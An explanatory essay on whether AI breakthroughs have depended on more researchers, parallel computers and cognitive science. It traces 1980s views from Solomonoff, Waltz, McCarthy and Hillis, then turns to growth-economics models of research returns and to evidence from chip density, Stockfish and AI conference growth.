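# Do AI breakthroughs depend on more researchers, parallel computing and cognitive science?

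## What does the argument claim, and who made it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines able to reason, see, plan and use language. In the 1980s several people in the field argued that it was being held back because too few researchers worked on the basic problems, computers did only one thing at a time, and nobody had an adequate science of the mind to build from. Each of these claims could be true without the others. None of these people fully held all three, and they contradict each other on some points.

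The shortages were supposed to hold back breakthroughs, meaning new methods or results that let AI systems do what no earlier system could. Steady improvement of known methods does not count. The research workforce is the people whose work produces new AI methods, measured by headcount or hours, so it does not include an engineer who sets up an existing program for a bank.

Until the late 1980s most researchers practised symbolic AI. They wrote rules by hand and programmed the computer to search through combinations of symbols for a solution. A smaller group built neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units, each a rough imitation of a nerve cell. A neural network learns from examples instead of following handwritten rules, adjusting the strengths of its connections until its answers come out right. Networks had been out of favour since 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour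 Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what the simplest networks cannot do. Papert recalled in *Artificial Intelligence* (1988), a special issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, that readers thought the book had discredited the whole approach, although it had shown much less than that. Networks had returned to favour by 1988, so suddenly that Papert would not have believed it when he helped plan the issue in late 1985.

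Most computers of the period had a single processor and did serial computation, in which each step must wait for the result of the one before. Parallel processing, which runs many calculations at the same time on many processors, was only beginning to be used outside the laboratory in the mid-1980s. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train, run or experiment on AI systems, whether on serial or parallel machines. Cognitive science is the study of the mind that combines psychology, neuroscience, linguistics, philosophy and computer science.

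AI had also just become a business. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Information Technology R&D* (1985), a study for the US Congress, industry spent between $66 million and $75 million on AI products in 1983, and market forecasters expected billions by the early 1990s. Much of the excitement was about expert systems, programs that copy a specialist's judgment as a set of if-then rules. They worked in narrow subjects, on tasks that required no common sense, and a practical system held fewer than 2,000 rules.

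### The two main texts

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) laid out seven milestones, from the Dartmouth summer meeting of 1956, which he took as the start of modern AI, to a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. He called one of them, a general theory of problem solving, the most critical bottleneck. The theory would cover learning, the invention of new concepts and the processes people call creative when a human performs them. He thought it might take 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. After that, he expected it to take five or ten years to get a machine that could improve itself and another that could read ordinary English, then a few more to reach human-level problem solving in several fields.

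David Waltz's essay appeared three years later, in the same issue of Daedalus as Papert's. Waltz thought that anyone who wanted a machine as intelligent as a person had to establish a science of cognition, devise adequate hardware, and engineer the software, sensors and parts that act on the world. These three problems look a lot like the three shortages, but manpower is missing from the list. Waltz discussed labour under software, where he warned against adding people.

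He also had a stake in the answer. He held a chair at Brandeis University and a senior post at Thinking Machines Corporation, which built the Connection Machine, a parallel computer with up to 65,536 processors. He admitted to being biased, as an advocate of new approaches who saw no way to extend the traditional ones to humanlike intelligence.

### Too few people, or too few on the right problems

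In two sentences about manpower, Solomonoff wrote that too few people in AI were working on general theory, and that the commercial success of expert systems had lured many bright graduate students away to industrial applications. More AI researchers would not have solved this problem if they had all built expert systems.

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", had made much the same complaint two years earlier. In the message he drafted as president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, AAAI (1983), he objected that AI did less basic research in proportion to applied work than the older sciences or computer science in general. He blamed this partly on the government, because the Mansfield amendment of 1970 had required the Defense Department, AI's main funder, to claim a military use for the research it supported. He also suspected that money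 had tempted some people out of research, though he admitted he did not know how many.

In his working notes for the message, McCarthy gave a more awkward explanation. He thought the imbalance came mainly from within AI itself, because basic research was very difficult, the right theory was unclear, and nobody could say precisely what the fundamental problems were. If he was right, adding researchers might mostly add people who did not know what to work on. A contributor to AI Magazine (1983) went further and blamed the poor state of AI research on a lack of serious leadership. On that view, the field needed a list of important issues and a standard for what counts as an advance. This diagnosis competes with the claim that AI had too few researchers, and it would call for a different remedy.

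The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 60 faculty members at the top schools worked in expert systems, natural language and computer vision, the subfields expected to produce most applications. They trained about 30 new PhDs a year, half of whom took jobs in industry. AI professors supervised an average of about ten graduate students each, compared with between less than one and about four in other fields. The Office's analysts called the faculty shortage acute. They added that useful AI work usually required an interdisciplinary team, a "critical mass" of people that only a few universities and companies had and that took years to assemble.

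These figures come from an earlier assessment by Waltz and a personal communication from another specialist. Waltz also sat on the Office's AI workshop, so the study is not independent confirmation of what he and his colleagues believed. The same analysts found the long-term outlook for technical manpower promising across information technology. Enrolments were rising fast, and some educators already feared a glut of computer scientists with bachelor's degrees.

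Waltz, by contrast, argued that coding a truly intelligent system by hand would be too slow and too unreliable, however many programmers were available, so the system would have to learn much of its own structure from experience. He expected such a system to be far larger than any program yet attempted. He also cited Frederick Brooks, who had written about building IBM's OS/360 operating system, for the point that adding more and more people to a software project does not speed it up. Waltz put the best team size at about five.

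Brooks's point concerns teams that build one program together. It does not show that a field with two thousand researchers makes no more discoveries than a field with one thousand, and Waltz did not claim that it does. Separate groups can pursue separate ideas in a way that programmers on a single operating system cannot. Solomonoff was much more optimistic about collaboration. In an afterthought to his essay, he supposed that two scientists working more or less independently accomplish about twice as much as one, and that two who communicate very well accomplish far more. He expected the largest gains inside a single big machine, whose parts could share everything with each other without being limited by speech.

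### The wrong kind of computer

Waltz complained that computer hardware was weak. He estimated that the most powerful computers of 1988 had about one four-millionth of the brain's processing power and about the same fraction of its memory. He also thought that serial machines had skewed the field's ideas.

In Waltz's account, symbolic AI treated a problem as a branching tree of choices. The program followed one branch, guided by rules of thumb, and backed up to try another if the first led nowhere. This method, heuristic search, is easy to run on a machine that does one thing at a time. When psychologists in the 1950s asked people to describe their thoughts while solving problems, the descriptions sounded like trial and error, which seemed to confirm the approach. In the late 1960s, when Waltz was a graduate student, the standard view was that a problem's nature determines what an efficient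 solution looks like, so a computer and a brain would develop similar structures for solving it. If that were true, the choice of hardware would hardly matter. Waltz came to think it was false, and that the computers people have limit the methods they consider.

Rules kept running into exceptions. A programmer writes that birds can fly, then amends the rule for penguins and ostriches. But a bird also cannot fly if it is dead or its feet are embedded in cement, and the list seems endless. Waltz preferred a method that he and his colleague Craig Stanfill had tried on the Connection Machine. Each processor held one past case, such as a patient's symptoms and diagnosis. The machine sent a new patient's symptoms to all the processors at once, each scored how closely its own case matched, and the system used the diagnoses from the closest matches. A serial computer can do the same, but it has to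 check the cases one at a time, just as it has to simulate the units of a neural network one at a time. Waltz listed large gaps in the method. For example, it made no use of a patient's history and could not work out that the dose of a drug should depend on body weight.

Waltz accepted Alan Turing's mathematical results, which show that any ordinary computer, given enough memory, can compute whatever any other computer can. He was therefore not claiming that parallel machines can compute things ordinary ones can't. A parallel machine gives more speed for the same money. Whether it also changes what researchers think of trying is a question about researchers, and is much harder to test.

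Solomonoff wanted parallel computers for two reasons. The first was economic. Serial machines seemed to have less capacity than the brain, anyone who hoped to emulate the brain needed at least as much, and large parallel machines were the cheapest way to get it. He therefore thought the compute was indispensable, and serial machines would have satisfied this part of his argument if someone had made them fast and cheap enough. The second reason was that the brain is itself a very large parallel computer, so people who design and study such machines may learn how it works.

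The British statistician I. J. Good had expressed this expectation twenty years earlier, in his 1965 essay "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He imagined a machine that would far surpass any human in every intellectual activity, and he expected it to need an extreme degree of parallel working. He suggested that its elements might communicate by tiny short-range radio transmitters.

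Waltz still expected hardware to be the easiest of his three problems, because of cost. Doubling the power of a serial machine usually more than doubled its price, since designers had to shrink the circuits, use exotic materials and pay for cooling. Doubling the power of a parallel machine meant adding processors, which could share the same disks and power supplies. Memory prices had also fallen tenfold every five years for thirty-five years. By extending such trends, he estimated that affordable hardware on the scale of the brain was about thirty years away. He had no comparable trend for cognitive science, and expected the rest of the work to continue well past that date.

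The Office of Technology Assessment's analysts were more guarded. They observed that the logical design of most commercial computers rested on concepts a few decades old, and they wanted Congress to consider funding prototypes of some new designs. They hoped parallel processing would bring AI "some relief", but the number of paths a program may have to search grows exponentially with the size of its store of knowledge, while a second processor at best halves the time. They thought machines would need better hardware, better software and fundamental advances in AI research to interpret complicated visual scenes. McCarthy's draft does not mention parallel machines. His only remark about hardware is a complaint that computer chess had become a sport often decided by faster machines.

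### No science of the mind

Waltz argued that there was no suitable science of cognition, only fragments of one, some of which were certainly wrong. Perception, memory, reasoning and attention were all still mysterious, and there was no science of knowledge either. He expected machines to absorb encyclopedias quite readily, but thought that deep understanding also requires grounding in perception and in the physical and social world.

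Waltz argued that people would need to know how minds are organised even if the system learned its own structure, because learning has to start from something. Infants of two months show surprise when one object seems to pass through another, before they can have learned about objects by touch. Newborn horses walk and avoid bumping into things within minutes. He thought it very unlikely that a large network with random connections could learn the organisation of an entire mind, and expected learning methods to produce only modules of one. Somebody would therefore have to find out what the innate structure is and build it in. Most of his case for cognitive science depends on this step. He did not claim to know how closely a machine would have to follow the human brain.

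Waltz's own history of the field complicates his case. AI had already borrowed from psychology in the 1950s, and Waltz says this helped lead it into heuristic search, which suggests that a wrong science of the mind can be worse for AI than none.

W. Daniel Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, disagreed with Waltz in the same issue of Daedalus. He argued that a little understanding could be enough to achieve a lot. Physicists can reproduce whirlpools and turbulence by letting billions of simplified particles collide on a grid, without being able to solve the equations of fluid flow. Hillis had run a simulated evolution in which hundreds of thousands of small programs competed at sorting numbers. After tens of thousands of generations they sorted very efficiently, though he did not understand in detail how they worked. He acknowledged that both examples had limits. The people who built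 the fluid model knew what they could leave out because they already knew a lot about fluids. And if the evolved programs had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix them.

Solomonoff's view was closer to Hillis's. He wrote that people need not know how the unconscious mind works to emulate it, and slavishly imitating conscious reasoning, as expert systems attempted to do, seemed to him a poor approach. He expected AI mainly to inform the study of the mind, rather than the reverse. People would learn about the brain from parallel machines, and a general theory of problem solving would probably help them understand the human mind much better than ever before. Good had earlier held a view closer to Waltz's. He thought that designers of an ultraintelligent machine would have to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both, and he offered a speculative theory of the brain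 to get them started.

Analysts at the Office of Technology Assessment traced AI's roots to cognitive psychology, linguistics and philosophy as well as engineering, and they said psychologists and brain physiologists were finding "clues" for smarter programs. This is a considerably weaker claim than saying that AI requires a science of the mind. McCarthy thought the key problem was how to formalise common sense knowledge and reasoning, and he proposed to tackle it with mathematical and logical theory rather than brain research.

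### Three meanings of "depends"

Some of the disagreement above is about facts, and some of it comes from the word "depends", which can carry at least three meanings.

The claim that a breakthrough depends on an input can mean that the breakthrough would not happen without it. Waltz held this about a science of cognition, and Solomonoff about computing capacity on the scale of the brain. This is a strong claim, since one clear counterexample refutes it. People are trivially necessary as long as they do all the research, so their necessity becomes a real question only if machines can do that work instead. Parallel processing is not strictly necessary, because a serial machine with enough memory and time reaches the same answer. A more useful test is whether anyone could have got the result on the serial machines of the day at a tolerable cost and within a tolerable time. For cognitive science,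 a breakthrough by people who made no use of findings about minds or brains would be evidence against the claim. Evidence in favour is harder to find. Even if a method came out of neuroscience, its inventors might have reached it another way, so one would want to see repeated failure without the science and success with it.

A weaker claim is that more of an input speeds up progress. Solomonoff's view on manpower is most naturally read this way, since he thought the shortage of theorists made a long wait worse, not that it made the theory impossible. A single case can't settle this claim. Testing it requires comparing periods, countries or research groups that had more of the input with others that had less but were otherwise similar. Such close matches are rare. Funding tends to pay for researchers and computers together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Breakthroughs also attract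 people, so a field may be crowded because of an earlier discovery. The clearest evidence against the claim would be a large increase in the input, sustained over many years, with no rise in the rate of breakthroughs.

The remaining meaning is that progress slows or stops unless the input *keeps growing*. This claim is wrong if progress continues at its old pace while the input stays level, and it has support if keeping that pace takes an ever larger input. This meaning fits researchers and compute, which come in quantities, much better than cognitive science, where what matters is whether the theory is right. It is also the only meaning that none of these texts from the 1980s asserts about people. Solomonoff's equations imply the reverse, since in them a scientific community of constant size keeps halving the cost of computing every four years indefinitely.

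## Why would progress need a growing number of researchers?

Economists have often shared Solomonoff's assumption that a research community of constant size can sustain steady progress. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, observed that most of the recent papers on economic growth assumed that a fixed number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate. Charles Jones had pointed out in 1995 that this assumption conflicts with US data. Productivity had grown at a stable or even falling rate for decades, while the research effort behind it had risen enormously. If a fixed workforce were enough for steady growth, a much larger one should have produced much faster growth.

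Jones proposed a different idea production function, an equation that relates the rate of technical progress to the number of researchers and the progress already made. His version allows ideas to become harder to find.

### The equation

(dA/dt)/A = α S^λ A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors engineers can fit on a chip, and S is the number of researchers. The derivative dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and dividing it by A gives a growth rate, such as 35% a year. The constant α only sets the scale. Most of the argument is about the exponents λ (lambda) and β (beta).

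λ describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.75, doubling them multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.75, or about 1.7. The rest of the effort goes to waste because some people duplicate each other's work and some tasks have to wait for others to finish. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) has the same exponent under the name of a "parallelization penalty". λ could in principle be above 1, if researchers make each other more productive, as Solomonoff hoped. The evidence leans the other way. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, cite a meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research input.

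β describes what past progress does to future progress. If β is 0, the same workforce achieves the same percentage growth however advanced the technology already is, which is Solomonoff's case. If β is above 0, growth gets harder, because researchers use up the easy ideas first. With β at 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given workforce can achieve. There may be other reasons for a positive β besides a dwindling stock of easy ideas. Bloom and colleagues mention evidence that inventors have been getting older when they first patent and have been working in larger teams, perhaps because they must learn more before they can add anything new.

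"Harder" here refers to percentage growth. Adding a million transistors to a chip was impossible in 1971 and is trivial now, so chip designers achieve far more in absolute terms than they used to. Bloom and colleagues admit that their paper's title would be more accurate as a question about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

### What a fixed workforce can achieve

Suppose that technology grows at a constant percentage rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too. But A^(−β) shrinks as technology advances, so S^λ has to grow just fast enough to cancel the shrinkage. Raising a growing quantity to a power multiplies its growth rate by that power. Writing g_A for the growth rate of technology and g_S for that of the workforce, this means λ g_S = β g_A, or

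g_A = λ g_S / β

If the workforce does not grow, g_S is zero and the only steady growth rate is zero. This doesn't mean that progress stops. With S fixed, α S^λ is just a number, which we can call c, and the equation becomes dA/dt = c A^(1−β). Dividing both sides by A^(1−β) and adding up over time shows that A^β rises in a straight line: A^β = A0^β + β c t, where A0 is the starting level and t is the number of years. The starting growth rate, g0, equals c A0^(−β). Substituting it and taking the root gives

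A = A0 (1 + β g0 t)^(1/β)

The growth rate after t years is g0 / (1 + β g0 t). It keeps falling but never reaches zero.

Suppose λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, values that roughly suit the US economy as a whole but are not estimates for AI. If the workforce doubles every five years, it grows at 13.9% a year with continuous compounding, and technology (A) grows at 0.75 × 13.9 / 2.4, or about 4.3% a year. After 50 years, A has risen about 8.7-fold. If employers instead freeze the headcount at the start, A rises only about 2.1-fold over the same period. Its growth rate halves in just under ten years and falls to 0.7% a year by year 50.

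The 8.7-fold gain takes ten doublings, which leave the field with 1,024 times as many researchers as it began with. No field can keep doubling its researchers for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that total global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, so it takes at least 14 years to double. A young field such as AI can grow faster for a while by drawing people from other fields.

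The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. When technology and cumulative research input both grow steadily, r is the number of times technology doubles each time the input doubles. In the example, r is about 0.31, so ten doublings of input yield a little over three doublings of technology.

*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) presents a growth model in which a shift towards more computer-intensive research permanently raises the growth rate. But the long-run rate is still proportional to population growth, so it would fall to zero if the population stopped growing.

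### Moore's law

The best-known test of the idea concerns computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. According to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), achieving that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Bloom and colleagues measured output by treating Moore's law as constant growth in chip density of 35% a year since 1971. To measure input, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers from around the world, then divided the total by the average earnings of men with a university degree. This gives the number of "effective researchers", meaning those the money could have hired. It differs from a headcount because some of the money went on equipment and materials. The number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate of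 chip density stayed about the same, so growth per effective researcher fell by an average of 6.8% a year.

The factor of 18 depends on whose spending is counted. Weighting each firm's budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors gives only an 8-fold rise in research effort, while a broader measure gives 26-fold. Counting Intel alone gives 347-fold, but Intel did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects its own growth. Assuming a λ of 0.75 instead of 1 reduces the annual decline from 6.8% to 5.1%. Even the lowest of these figures makes it unlikely that a fixed workforce could have kept up the pace.

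A fixed workforce might not have been a disaster for chips, which have a β of only about 0.2, compared with about 3 for the whole US economy. Productivity per researcher fell so fast because firms put so much effort into research, and they did so because better chips were worth it. If firms had kept research at its 1971 level, the formula for a constant workforce, with a β of 0.2, implies that chip density would still have risen about a thousandfold by 2014. That is substantial progress, though far less than the three-million-fold rise that doubling every two years gives.

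Bloom and colleagues found much the same pattern elsewhere, though not everywhere. For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s, while growth per effective researcher halved about every 13 years. But research productivity rose slightly on one measure of cotton yields, and in cancer research it rose until the mid-1980s, then declined. They acknowledge that used-up ideas may not be the whole explanation. Firms may have shifted their research towards defending their market positions, or governments may have neglected basic research. If so, hiring more people for the same kind of work would not address the problem. McCarthy made a similar complaint in 1983.

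### The trouble with separating λ and β

Erdil and his co-authors at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, fitted the equation to the same US productivity data and ran into a serious problem.

Suppose a field's workforce doubles every five years. One economist believes that λ is 1 and β is 3.2, while another believes that λ is 0.1 and β is 0.32. The ratio of λ to β is about 0.31 in both cases, so both economists predict steady growth of 4.3% a year, and no amount of data from a period of steady growth can settle their dispute. But if the headcount were frozen for 50 years, the first would expect technology to reach 1.9 times its starting level, and the second would expect 5.2 times.

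The real data are nearly this unhelpful, because US productivity and research effort have risen together, with a correlation of 0.974. *Estimating Idea Production* gives a rule of thumb that a correlation of ρ multiplies the useful sample size by 1 − ρ² when estimating the exponents separately. The 67 years from 1948 to 2014 are therefore worth about three data points. The best-fitting λ was 1.33 (standard error 0.82), and the best-fitting β was 5.42 (standard error 2.51).

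These errors are so large that Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the amount of research had no effect on progress. They concluded that the raw data give no particular support to the claim that a growing researcher population drove US productivity growth.

The ratio r can still be estimated, and for many purposes r is enough. The simplest method divides the growth rate of productivity by that of research input. US productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so r is about 0.27. The full statistical model gives 0.25, with a standard error of 0.056, provided that λ is above zero. Modellers often start from an estimate of r. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, takes such an estimate, chooses a value for λ, and calculates β from the two.

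I find this reply only half satisfying.

It can be used to calculate how fast a workforce must grow to maintain a given pace, but not how much a hiring freeze would slow progress, which the two economists show depends on β itself. It also assumes that research effort matters. That is reasonable, since there would have been no research without researchers, but the US data don't establish it.

### Estimates for software

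Separating the exponents requires a field in which research effort has changed unevenly. Erdil and colleagues found one in computer chess. Whenever developers update Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, they estimate how much its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, has risen. The researchers counted a gain of about 99 points as a doubling of efficiency, because giving the program twice the computing time produces the same gain. They measured research input by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

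The two series move together much less closely than the US ones, so the estimates are far more precise. The estimate of λ is 0.39 and that of β is 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. A λ of zero fits these data significantly worse. These data do provide some evidence that more research input speeds up progress, but the input here is tests run on computers, and we don't know how closely those track the number of people with ideas to test. Causation may also run the other way, if developers run more tests when the program seems easier to improve.

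The simple method of dividing growth rates fails badly here, giving an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. Stockfish also improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. This leap is the closest thing to a breakthrough in the series, and the fitted model rarely produced one like it in simulations, even though it allowed for sudden jumps. This kind of equation is much better suited to steady improvement than to the breakthroughs the 1980s argument was about.

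The researchers had far less data for four other fields. They had only one average rate of progress for each, and they measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on the subject. The table gives the median estimate of r for these four fields, with the range that has a 90% probability under their model.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
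| Chess (Stockfish) | frequent measurements, 2013–2024 | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Computer vision | 9 months, 2012–2022 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 11 months, 2015–2019 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers (programs that test whether a logical formula can be true) | 2 years, 1997–2018 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 6.3 years, 1998–2018 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

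These inputs are rough. The two-year doubling time for SAT, for example, combines the usual two-year doubling time for hardware with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware. Each field also has only one data point, so nobody can check whether the equation fits.

Counting authors causes further problems. A count of specialists in a new field starts near zero, so it grows faster than a count of everyone whose work might help, and faster measured growth in the input lowers the estimate of r. Leaving out the compute that researchers use for experiments raises the estimate if that compute has grown faster than the number of authors, because progress due partly to compute is then attributed entirely to people.

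Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises these results cautiously. It gives most weight to chess, which has the best data, and treats none of the other estimates as significantly above 1, although the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more confident that AI software improves faster than the research effort behind it grows.

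Whether r is above 1 matters mainly if AI systems come to do the research themselves, because better software would then supply more research effort. While people do the research, an r above 1 means that technology grows by a larger percentage than research input, but progress still needs more researchers. With an r of 1.44, for example, research input must grow by about 7% a year for technology to grow by 10%.

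### How far can people divide the work?

A single exponent may be too simple to describe what happens when a field hires more people. Brooks's law, named after Frederick Brooks, whom Waltz cited, holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from colleagues who are already behind schedule, and everyone has more people to talk to. A team of n people has n(n−1)/2 channels of communication, one for each pair. A team of five has 10 channels, a team of ten has 45 and a team of fifty has 1,225.

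Suppose each pair of people in a team has to spend one hour of a 40-hour week keeping each other informed. Five people then have a total of 180 hours left for other work, and twenty people have 420. Each new member after the twenty-first reduces the total. Forty people have 40 hours left, and forty-one have none. No positive value of λ can reproduce this decline, because S^λ always rises with S.

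Research fields reduce the time researchers spend coordinating by splitting into groups that have little contact with each other. But the groups may then solve the same problem twice, and somebody still has to combine their results.

Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research can be divided among more people only up to a point. The argument starts from a difference between goods and ideas: two identical factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce only one paper's worth of knowledge. Extra researchers therefore help only if they can do different useful work at the same time and then combine the results.

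The standard equation allows for some waste through λ, but it assumes that every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they must find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

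He calls such tools "parallelization technology" and proposes that progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, research effort or the technology for dividing and coordinating it. If the technology is scarcer, hiring more people achieves nothing until the tools improve. Trammell's argument is theoretical, and he has no measurement of where the ceiling lies in any field. He also thinks that a lack of research effort has usually been the tighter limit in the past, which is consistent with the complaint that AI in the 1980s had too few people.

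Trammell suggests an experiment that could help measure the ceiling. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and see at what size the additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. With careful design, this would separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem, which was not possible with 67 years of US data.

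## Have more researchers brought more breakthroughs?

AI has far more researchers now than it had when Solomonoff complained that too few people worked on general theory. That growth is the closest thing to a test of his complaint, but an imperfect one, because the available figures count papers or authors rather than people looking for new methods. Many researchers also join a field only after it has succeeded.

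### Counting the researchers

The quickest way to track the field's growth is to count the papers submitted to its main conferences. The largest, NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), received fewer than 1,500 submissions in 2012, 3,240 in 2017 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its organisers. The number has doubled about every three years since 2017. Two other leading conferences have also grown very large. ICML received 12,107 submissions in 2025, and ICLR's submissions rose from about 11,600 for its 2025 meeting to more than 19,000 for 2026.

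The number of researchers almost certainly did not grow by nearly two-thirds in that one year. Submissions rise faster than the number of researchers if each person submits more papers than before. One researcher may co-author a dozen papers and resubmit rejected ones to the next conference, and language models have made papers quicker to write.

Counting authors avoids some of this. For the survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six leading venues, including the three conferences above, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. For the next edition, the research group AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. The number of addresses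 barely changed, although NeurIPS submissions rose by nearly a fifth from 2022 to 2023. It depends partly on how many addresses the organisers could find, so it may hide some growth in the number of authors.

An author count includes a student who helped with one experiment and then left the field, and it leaves out anyone whose work was never published. It also depends heavily on which venues and years are searched. For example, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, found 27,172 authors at US institutions alone by searching six years of papers from 20 journals and conferences.

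The most serious gap concerns researchers at the leading developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Portfolio reports that the organisers of the latest survey think it under-represents researchers at these companies, which have been publishing less and less at the conferences. The conference figures may therefore increasingly omit the people most likely to produce the next breakthrough. The companies' total headcounts are a poor substitute, since they include lawyers and sales staff.

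The Office of Technology Assessment's figures from the 1980s imply that the main applied subfields had about 660 professors and graduate students at the top US schools. Their coverage differs too much from that of later counts to calculate a meaningful ratio, but it's hard to see how correcting for the difference would make the growth since then small.

### Has progress sped up as well?

Most researchers think so. Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether the area of AI they had worked in longest had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time there. In 2016, 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. The figures were 56% and 18% in 2022, and 60% and 17% in 2023. In 2016 the surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By late 2024 the date was 2042, Portfolio reports.

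I wouldn't put much weight on either result. The median respondent in 2023 had spent five years in their area, so a typical answer compares two consecutive periods of two or three years. People also move into areas that are taking off, which makes them more likely to have seen progress speed up. The forecasts also depend on the wording. When the 2024 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the forecast was 2098. Neither question separates breakthroughs from steady improvement of known methods.

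Even if progress did speed up as the workforce grew, the order of events makes it hard to credit the extra people. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks, appeared in 2012, when the NeurIPS conference was about a fifteenth of its 2025 size. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in 2017, when the conference was still less than a sixth of that size. Most of the growth came after both, so the breakthroughs may have attracted the people rather than the reverse.

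Separating cause from effect would require a change in the number of researchers that had nothing to do with AI's prospects. A sudden change in visa rules might provide one, because it would move researchers between countries without making the field any more or less promising. One of the researchers surveyed by Gelles and colleagues complained that foreign students do excellent PhDs in the United States and then struggle to continue there. If the rules changed, an economist could compare what happened in each country afterwards. But AI researchers publish internationally, so a country that lost half its researchers could still use everyone else's ideas.

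### Can a field become too crowded?

Adding researchers may slow a field down. Johan Chu and James Evans argued this in "Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" (2021). They examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to see how citations changed as the number of papers published each year in a subject rose.

"Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science" found that as fields grew, citations went increasingly to already famous papers. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%. The most-cited papers also tended to stay the same from year to year, and a new paper had less chance of ever becoming one of them.

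Chu and Evans thought readers and reviewers with too much to read cope by relating each new paper to work they already know, so a paper that doesn't fit gets little attention. When many new ideas arrive at once, they also compete with each other, and none gains a following. If this is right, a field can double its researchers and become worse at recognising breakthroughs, even if it produces more of them.

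I doubt that the finding fully applies to AI. Citations measure attention, and a stable list of classics may just mean that a field has found something that works. The transformer also fits the theory poorly. It arrived when the field was already producing thousands of papers a year, and within a few years it had largely replaced the networks then used to process language. Unlike many sciences, AI has shared benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, so a strange new method can get noticed by achieving the best score.

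But that success may also have narrowed the field. Gelles and colleagues cite earlier research that found signs that AI papers had become less diverse and more technically concentrated. Chu and Evans would predict this, but it doesn't show that crowding was the cause. Researchers may have converged on a few methods because those methods were the best available, or because companies with large computers preferred them.

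### Small teams and enormous salaries

Famous AI results often come from small teams. AlexNet's paper has three authors and the transformer's has eight. A field of twenty thousand researchers could contain thousands of teams that size, which seems to count against the view that AI needs a larger workforce.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is a more recent example. Around the start of 2025, it surprised the industry with language models that came close to the best American ones. The technical report on its V3 model lists about 200 contributors, some of whom labelled data or worked on compliance. OpenAI employed well over a thousand people at the time, though many of them were not researchers. But DeepSeek's models are better evidence about efficiency than about breakthroughs. OpenAI had already released a model that reasoned at length before answering, so DeepSeek's researchers knew this was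 possible when they released their own.

Like the small teams, the salaries that companies offer suggest that researchers are not interchangeable, even though counting them gives each one equal weight. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. No company would pay this if any other researcher could do the same work.

The high pay doesn't show that the number of researchers is unimportant, though. Pay tends to rise when capable researchers are scarce, and that shortage was part of the original complaint. Pay also partly reflects how much compute a company has. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computers and one person's ideas let it get 1% more out of them, those ideas are worth about $100 million a year to the company. The same ideas would have been worth far less in 1985. Companies may also be paying to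 learn what a rival knows, or to stop the rival from using it, neither of which does much for the field as a whole.

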